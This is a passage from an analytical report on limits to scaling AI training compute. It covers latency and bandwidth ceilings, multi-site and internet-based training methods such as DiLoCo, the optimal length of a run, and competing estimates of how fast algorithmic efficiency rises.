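Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation that searches for the best way to divide a three-month training run among chips. They found that, with H100s in groups of eight on a standard network, utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain when the run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. When they published, that was about a hundred times the largest run to date.

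Faster chips do not necessarily raise this limit. It was 3 × 10^27 FLOP for Nvidia's V100 and 3 × 10^28 for the A100, but slightly lower for the newer H100. A chip that calculates faster also has to receive data faster, and from the A100 to the H100, the arithmetic speed of an eight-GPU node roughly tripled while its network bandwidth only doubled.

Latency, the minimum delay before a result arrives however little data it contains, also sets a harder limit. One matrix multiplication and its associated communication take at least about 9 microseconds, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. A model with 100 blocks needs at least 400 such operations in sequence for each step, or 3.6 milliseconds. Three months then allow about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, that comes to 9 × 10^15 tokens. A common rule for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, is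 to train on 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Under this rule, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, no matter how many chips the developer buys.

According to these results, how well extra chips substitute for faster ones depends on the bottleneck. While chips work efficiently, doubling their number doubles the training speed, so the elasticity of speed with respect to the number of chips is one. When network bandwidth becomes the bottleneck, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the chips then raises the speed by only 59 to 68 percent, an elasticity of two thirds to three quarters. When latency is the bottleneck, the elasticity is zero, so adding chips doesn't raise the speed.

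The estimates of these limits are much less certain than the mechanism behind them. Both limits scale with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so a tenfold larger batch would raise them a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had found something closer to the cube root, and using their estimate in the simulation raised the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Bergsma and colleagues' later result falls between the two. If developers increase parameters and tokens equally, tokens grow with the square root of compute and the critical batch size grows with about the fourth root of compute, so the original baseline looks too pessimistic.

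Better hardware also helps, most when several things improve together. In the simulation, cutting all latencies to a tenth raised the efficient limit to 10^29 FLOP, and linking every H100 at the speed of Nvidia's fastest local connections raised it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raised it to 5 × 10^31. Specialized networks already on sale in 2024 could support runs of about 10^30 FLOP. However, the simulation assumed that chips never fail, and failures matter in clusters of a million chips.

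Frontier runs are approaching the lower limit. Grok 4, the largest known run in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP around the end of 2027. Cost may stop this growth before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a 10^30 FLOP run would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### One run across several sites

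Large developers already train across more than one building. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Microsoft plans a network to connect its large AI sites in different regions. Developers spread training out mainly because it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of electricity in each of many places than several gigawatts in one.

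Epoch AI analysed an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Together, the sites would have 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. At 30 percent utilization, they would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

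Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch. Epoch AI extrapolated from Bergsma and colleagues to estimate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The sites would have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second at every step to add no more than 5 percent to the training time.

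Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, which leaves ample time. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI put the cost of the fibre and switches at only $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of GPUs.

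This run would be larger than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's efficient limit, but the example only partly answers their estimate, because Epoch AI assumed that developers had already solved the problem of coordinating chips within each site. Most of the difference comes from the batch size, which is about 275 times the 4 million tokens in the earlier formulas. The estimate of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from models with at most a few billion parameters, and DeepSeek's V3 model used batches of at most 63 million. By Bergsma and colleagues' formula, training at the critical batch size also takes twice as many tokens as training with small batches. A single site could avoid some of those extra tokens by using a smaller batch.

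Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is the hardest kind of training to spread across distant chips. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. This is easier to spread out because chips can generate the attempts separately, using weights that are a few updates out of date. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute, distant chips become more useful.

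### Exchanging results less often

Developers can change the training method so that it needs less communication, instead of building a faster network. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Several groups of chips, called learners, each keep a copy of the model and train it separately on different data. After a set number of steps, each learner subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The system averages these differences, treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update a shared model, from which all the learners continue. The researchers found that learners could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges, cutting total traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of performance.

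Each exchange still involves the whole model, so DiLoCo needs a fast connection for short periods. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends one fragment of the model at a time while training continues. When it sends the data as 4-bit numbers, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Every learner still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Learners send fragments to a central program, which waits briefly and then combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. If a learner's chips fail, the others continue training.

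Failures become routine in large clusters. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds on average. In a simulation with that failure rate, standard training spent 27 percent of its time on useful work, or 58 percent if it could drop the failed chips and continue. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners reached 88 percent. The researchers simulated the large cluster by adjusting training runs on roughly a thousand real chips, so the result depends on how well they modelled the failures.

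The method also lets developers combine old and new chips. When a run mixed two generations of Google's TPUs, the decoupled version spent 100 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 84 percent for a version in which all the learners waited for one another. Their benchmark scores were similar. If new chips improve more slowly, old ones will remain worth using for longer, and a method that can include them will make more chips available for training.

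In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronization. Another variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), lets the copies of the model differ slightly after each exchange.

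Estimates differ on how much efficiency these methods lose. Epoch AI calculated from a 2025 study of DiLoCo that going from one learner to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at the same rate, 10,000 learners would need about six times as much compute as a centralized run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no loss with eight learners for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Without failures, a 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for standard training.

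Benchmarks measure such losses only roughly, but a 1.5-fold loss should probably have been visible. Elsewhere in the same paper, about 20 times as much compute raised the average text score by ten points, so losing a factor of 1.5 should lower it by a little over one point. The newer method therefore seems to lose less than the older estimate implies, at least with a few large learners, though nobody has shown the same for thousands of small ones.

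### Training over the open internet

Ordinary internet connections are too slow for standard data parallelism. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, and at that speed training a model like DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI. Community projects therefore have to exchange results rarely and compress them heavily.

One of the largest such runs produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained it over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with the hardware could join, and at least 70 did during the run. After every 20 minutes of training (30 steps), each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes, rounded to 2 bits each, which reduced the data sent more than 146-fold.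 Each participant also recorded what it had left out and added most of that to later updates.

Each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5 percent of their time computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model only a seventh the size, the figure was about 82 percent. These percentages account for time lost to communication, but not for any reduction in how much the model learns per operation.

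Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent but did better on several other tests. The comparison shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model, but we can't tell from it how much training this way reduces performance, because the models learned from different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

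Other groups claim larger models. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained one with 107 billion parameters over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces pretraining at a similar scale. But parameter count is a poor measure of a run's size, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

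Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five to six years. Epoch AI expects gathering enough chips to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Idle chips are therefore a poor substitute for a large cluster, even though enough of them exist in theory.

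### How long a run can last

Longer runs have contributed a third of the growth in training compute, but runs will probably stop getting longer soon. This is because starting a run commits a developer to the chips and algorithms available at the time, while a rival who waits can use better ones.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that lasts t years does work proportional to t, but its chips and algorithms are t years old when it ends. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of G each year, the run's effective compute is proportional to t × G^(−t), which is largest when t = 1/ln G. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35, so G is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

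Growing training budgets would shorten the limit on run length further, but Epoch AI left them out because developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. Longer runs would make sense if developers could adopt better algorithms midway just as easily.

Training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, slightly slower than in the fit that starts in 2018. At that rate, it will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

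Slower progress in chips would relax the limit on run length, because waiting for better hardware would bring less benefit. If performance per dollar stopped improving while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the best length would rise from 8.6 to 10.9 months. Each run could then use 27 percent more compute, but this one-time increase would be smaller than the gain from one year of the lost hardware progress.

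Once training time stops growing, the number of chips in the largest runs will have to grow about 2.6-fold a year, instead of 1.69-fold, to match the growth in the table above. If single chips also stopped getting faster, the number would have to grow about 3.65-fold a year.

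## Algorithmic efficiency and how fast it rises

A developer who cannot get more or faster chips can still make progress by finding methods that need less compute. Since 2025, researchers' central estimates of how fast this efficiency rises have ranged from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The largest training runs use about five times as much compute each year, so on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency may contribute less than compute does or nearly twice as much.

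Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly, from each published model's training compute, its score on some measure of capability and its release date. Developers often keep training compute secret, and most benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two, so the estimates rest on little data.

### Holding capability fixed

The simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute needed fell. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown) did this for image classifiers and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

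Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of 12 score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached the level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of each level gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60 for the title.

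The rate of decline varied enormously between score levels. At a score of 50, where Scher had only two record-setting models, the compute requirement fell twofold a year. At 45 it fell 30,000-fold a year, because he projected a steep seven-month drop to a full year. Ho and colleagues give an even more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Projecting that difference over a year would give a 244-million-fold gain (5^12).

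A commenter suspected that Scher's results depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which had used a lot of compute relative to their ability. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. He forecast a 20-fold improvement for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat an earlier achievement. That compute can fall faster than the compute needed for something new, because once one developer reaches a new level, others know that it is possible, may learn how to do it, and can train smaller models on the leading model's output (distillation). Forecasts of the best models depend on how much further a leading developer gets with a given amount of compute. That is harder to measure,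 because nobody in 2023 trained a model with 2023's algorithms and 2026's compute.

Another way to measure algorithmic progress is to hold compute fixed and see how much capability has risen. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters and uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, gpt-oss-20b could train on almost 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3 with the same compute.

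Anson Ho, lead author of the benchmark paper, discusses this pair in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review for Epoch AI. Plotting MMLU scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models gives a line that indicates how much compute a model of that kind would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The implied efficiency gain is 2 to 5 times a year over the five years between the two models, or roughly 40-fold to 4,000-fold in total.

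The estimated gain depends heavily on the slope of that line. The later models on it also had better algorithms than GPT-3, so the line probably overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, so some of its advantage comes from extra inference compute.

### Fitting a model of compute and date

The alternative is to fit one formula to many models. Ho and colleagues used their formula C = k log F + b to calculate b, the quality of the algorithms, for every model with a known training compute F. They set k to 0.168, its average over the three Llama families. Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k gives the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of efficiency, so efficiency rose each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

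Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it greatly change the estimated gain. The estimate is 5 times a year using the original Llama family, 4 using Llama 2, and 20 using Llama 3.1, which has a lower k. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried several other methods.

| Method used by Ho and colleagues | Gain per year | Range |
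|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from Llama families, models with the highest b | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from a line through all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |

The estimates from the regression and from the line through all models differ by a factor of seven because compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects on capability hard to separate. The line ignores release dates and so attributes every gain to compute, which gives a k of 0.22. The regression attributes some of the gain to release date, and k falls to about 0.12.

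In his review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency rises 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is meant to cover all training, including the stages after pretraining. Ho considers the evidence poor but doubts that several different approaches would all point to rapid gains by coincidence. He is also uneasy that his estimate makes DeepSeek's V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design.

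### When laboratories differ

An earlier statistical estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, was about 3 times a year for 2012 to 2023. It relied on the assumption that algorithmic quality depends only on the date, as if all developers in a given year were equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this can distort the result. In his simplified version, a model's error at predicting text, L, follows

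ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β ε

where D is the amount of training data, Y is the year, Y₀ is the starting year and B is a constant. The last term, ε, is how much better the developer's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of progress is β_year/β, the yearly benefit of better algorithms relative to the benefit of more data.

Researchers can't observe ε. If the most skilled developers also use the most data, part of the effect of their skill is attributed to data, so β comes out too high and progress looks too slow. If they use less data, β comes out too low and progress looks too fast. Either is plausible, because good data engineering and good algorithms tend to go together, but a developer that is already ahead has less reason to pay for an enormous run.

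The bias can be large. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between skill and data produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 percent. To judge the actual bias, he compared the 2024 paper's β of about 0.04 with a value of about 0.37 from experiments in which researchers kept the algorithms fixed. Taken at face value, this means the estimated rate was about nine times too high. Since the rate is a logarithm, dividing it by nine would turn a threefold yearly gain into a gain of 13 percent. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

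This problem affects Ho and colleagues' 2025 method less, because they estimated k within families of models that share a recipe. But they still compared b across developers, so part of the rise in b may reflect which developers happened to be ahead at the time.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to training compute, release period and developer. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times as efficiently. Within a single developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for release period.

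With these differences separated out, the gain common to all developers was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.5 times a year, near the low end of the other estimates but far above 13 percent. Some bias probably remains, because the regression treats each developer's advantage as constant over time.

### Post-training and benchmark tuning

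After pretraining, developers train a model further on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. They publish too little about how much compute this post-training uses for anyone to fit a reliable trend, and the available estimates mostly reflect pretraining. This missing data matters more as post-training grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

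The existing figures measure gains from particular techniques, not yearly rates of improvement. Ho's review lists estimates that a single post-training innovation usually helps as much as using 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and that early reasoning models brought a gain of about tenfold on difficult science and mathematics questions.

Missing data can bias estimates of the trend in either direction. Researchers who measure only how well a model predicts text overlook the benefits of post-training. Benchmarks capture those benefits, but researchers who use them without counting post-training compute mistake extra compute for better algorithms.

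Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train specifically for them. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks where at least one major developer had published a score with benchmarks where none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With k at 0.168, that difference equals the effect of about doubling training compute, which is small compared with several years of sixfold gains.

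However, this test can detect only tuning to particular benchmarks. A developer that trains heavily on mathematics will do better on every mathematics test, whether or not it publishes the scores. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a mathematics benchmark, the common gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and they suggested that some developers had targeted mathematics. Such targeting would produce real progress in mathematics, but the larger gain would overstate progress in general.

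### The cost of running a model

Training efficiency determines how much compute a developer uses once, before releasing a model. The efficiency of running a model determines how much compute each answer takes, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Per token, running a model takes about a third as much compute as training it. A developer that halves a model's size and trains it on ten times as many tokens uses five times as much training compute, but half as much to produce each token. Reasoning models can reach a given score with less training compute, but they use more compute per answer because they write much more.

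In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated running efficiency from prices. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted the logarithm of this cost as a function of the model's score and the date. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

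Cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins account for some of that fall. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3 times a year. They attribute this gain to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation.

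Rates vary widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, total prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and wrote longer answers.

The match between this threefold gain and the 2024 estimate for training is probably a coincidence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on large language models (LLMs), that the similar numbers for training and running have quite different causes. He thinks running costs have fallen mainly because developers keep distilling better large models into small ones.

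A forecaster therefore has to choose the right kind of efficiency. Training efficiency determines how capable a model a developer can build with a given amount of training compute, and running efficiency determines how many copies the developer can run. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI systems that do research, so he needs running efficiency. He found that sources disagree about efficiency gains by an order of magnitude, and that this disagreement adds more uncertainty to his forecast than all his other inputs combined.

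### Better data or better algorithms

Most of these estimates of "algorithmic progress" count any saving in training compute, including savings that don't come from better algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that much of the recent gain comes from better training data. Developers once trained models on web pages with little filtering, but now they pay experts to write problems and solutions, generate synthetic data with other models, and build copies of websites and software in which models can practise.

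Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although he considers their architectures and training set-ups practically identical. He also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI. Each has revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it comes from large AI developers. He thinks models have improved partly as students do when they prepare for a particular exam.

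The Qwen3 example is an imperfect comparison because Qwen3 also trained on more data, which takes more compute. Millidge proposes a better test: train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same compute each time. He would bet heavily that the data would make most of the difference. Mertens and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. They found that Microsoft was the most efficient developer, and Microsoft makes the Phi models, a well-known example of what synthetic data can do for small models.

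Distillation alone doesn't seem to explain the fast estimates. Ho and colleagues found that efficiency grew 6 times a year when they excluded distilled models and 5 times when they included them. This is only weak evidence against Millidge, because developers rarely disclose how much synthetic data they use. One commenter accepted his claim but questioned its importance, arguing that developers can keep identifying skills that models lack and creating data to teach them, so progress from data could continue for a long time.

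Comparing published models often cannot establish how fast algorithmic efficiency rises. DeepMind's Gopher (2021) matched two families of models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. A commenter on Byrnes's essay presented this as a large gain made without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind may also have had better methods that it did not publish.

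Byrnes doubts that algorithms in the narrow sense have improved quickly. He estimates that the efficiency of the core learning algorithm rose less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026, or about 30 percent a year. This excludes the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. His estimate combines a factor of up to 3 for designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes, and 2 for improvements he may have missed.

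He attributes other progress to better data, longer context and software that makes fuller use of the chips. Gains from such software are limited because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent. He treats reasoning and training on human feedback as important advances that aren't naturally measured as saved compute.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2's benchmark scores and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from data. Excluding hardware prices, efficiency would have risen 100-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.9 a year. Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so the split shows only that his account could be right.

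Byrnes's estimate of a 12.5-fold gain from algorithms and better use of hardware is hard to reconcile with the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues give for matching GPT-2 at predicting text over the same period. Better data should help less with text prediction than with benchmarks, so it seems unlikely to explain the difference. Programmers may have tuned their methods unusually closely to this one small target, but the gap suggests that Byrnes's estimate is too low, at least for small models.

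Commenters on the first version of the essay also thought Byrnes had left out too much. Recent models from DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot AI use more than a dozen techniques not in the experiments he relied on. One of these, a training method called Muon, may double efficiency by itself. A coauthor of the experiments confirmed that they covered only innovations up to mid-2023. In response to the comments, Byrnes added some of the missing techniques to the second version and raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5 to the 10 given above.

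Another commenter objected that training for reasoning does count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one. This is right if efficiency means the training compute needed to reach a given capability, although the small model then uses more compute at inference.

Byrnes's warning about double counting applies whichever estimate is right. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress raised efficiency about fourfold a year, including gains from better ways of running models on hardware. Suppose a company buys more chips, communication delays cut utilization from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. The company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who had already counted the new chips at 60 percent utilization would count the same gain twice by including that figure.

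### Whether data should be a separate factor

A single number for algorithms and data is enough to measure how much training compute developers save. The contributions of the two are also hard to separate. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, for example, neither the new method nor the suitable problems would have achieved much alone. Synthetic data is itself the output of an algorithm.

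Treating data as a separate driver, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, is better for predicting whether the gains will continue, because data depends on different inputs. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, data contributes directly to capability, so a data shortage could limit progress even if algorithms kept improving.

Treating data as a separate factor also makes it easier to estimate the effect of slower chip progress. Expert-written data depends on wages and the number of experts available, and hardly at all on chips. Generating synthetic data takes inference compute, so the gains from it would probably slow if chips stopped getting cheaper.

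## Algorithmic gains that depend on the amount of compute

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually give a single rate of improvement, such as 3x or 10x per year. This assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If the proportion grows with the size of the run, part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from using more compute, and that part would slow if compute grew more slowly.

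### Parallel and diverging curves

For a fixed method, a language model's error at predicting text falls roughly as a power of training compute:

L = E + a T^(−α)

L is the loss, or error, and T is training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and α sets how steeply the rest falls as compute grows. A new method with the same α but a smaller a reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so its curve runs parallel to the old one on logarithmic axes. Effective compute is well defined only in this case.

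Now suppose the old method has an α of 0.08, the new one has 0.10, and the two perform equally well at 10^16 FLOP. The old method then needs ten times as much compute to match the new one at 10^20 FLOP, and a hundred times as much at 10^24 FLOP. In general, the gain from a scale-dependent innovation grows in proportion to T^s, where s = (new α / old α) − 1, or 0.25 in this example.

In Ho and colleagues' capability formula, C = k log F + b, such an innovation raises the slope k, while an ordinary one raises only the intercept b. They considered this possibility but could not test it because they had too few frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute.

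### Replacing the parts of a Transformer

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

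| Component | Newer choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through the network | Before each block | After each block | 1.87× |
| Optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which represents word order | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function, the nonlinear step in each block | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
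| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of updates over the run | Cosine decay | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the four components other than the optimizer predicts a combined gain of 3.55-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced all four together, they measured a gain of only 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold if they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They suggest that the parts of a design suit one another, so replacing just one does more damage than its real contribution would imply.

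They also replaced the whole Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was the leading design for language before 2017. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the same loss. Everything they tested therefore gave less than a tenfold gain at this small scale. From other studies, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

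### LSTMs, Transformers and Chinchilla

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text to test whether the gains grew with scale. Loss fell with compute with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grew with compute (s is about 0.39). A Transformer with the four older components had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089, and changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. Among the changes they tested, only the switch from LSTMs to Transformers produced a gain that depended strongly on scale.

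They identified one more scale-dependent change by calculation, in how developers divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any additional compute into larger models, with parameters growing as T^0.73 and training tokens as T^0.27, where T is compute. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate this.

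Kaplan's rule gets worse as compute grows, because it leaves large models with too little data. By the formula in the paper, switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. This gain came from correcting a mistake, so a developer who already follows the Chinchilla rule cannot get it again.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to the compute used in frontier training runs. They have since revised some of the figures.

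| Result | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| The same comparison at a lower loss | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain at 2023 frontier compute | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share of that total from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. In the latest version, the total gain for 2023 includes a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule, and a factor of 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction. The earlier version also extrapolated to 2025, at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, where the total gain was 21,400-fold and the two changes made up 91 percent of it.

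The earlier total for 2023 was about 3 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and the latest total is 6.5 times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could explain the difference. The revision halved the total but hardly changed the share, so their conclusion about what drove progress is more stable than their estimate of how much progress there was.

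### How far the curves can be trusted

These large totals come from extrapolating small experiments. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the gains in the earlier version were 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Compute rose by a factor of 30 and the gain by a factor of 4.1, so the exponent s is log 4.1 / log 30, or about 0.42. If the same trend continues from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP, compute rises by a factor of 10^8 and the gain by a factor of about 2,200. The Transformer would then be about 14,000 times as efficient as the LSTM, or about 8,000 times with the revised s of 0.39.

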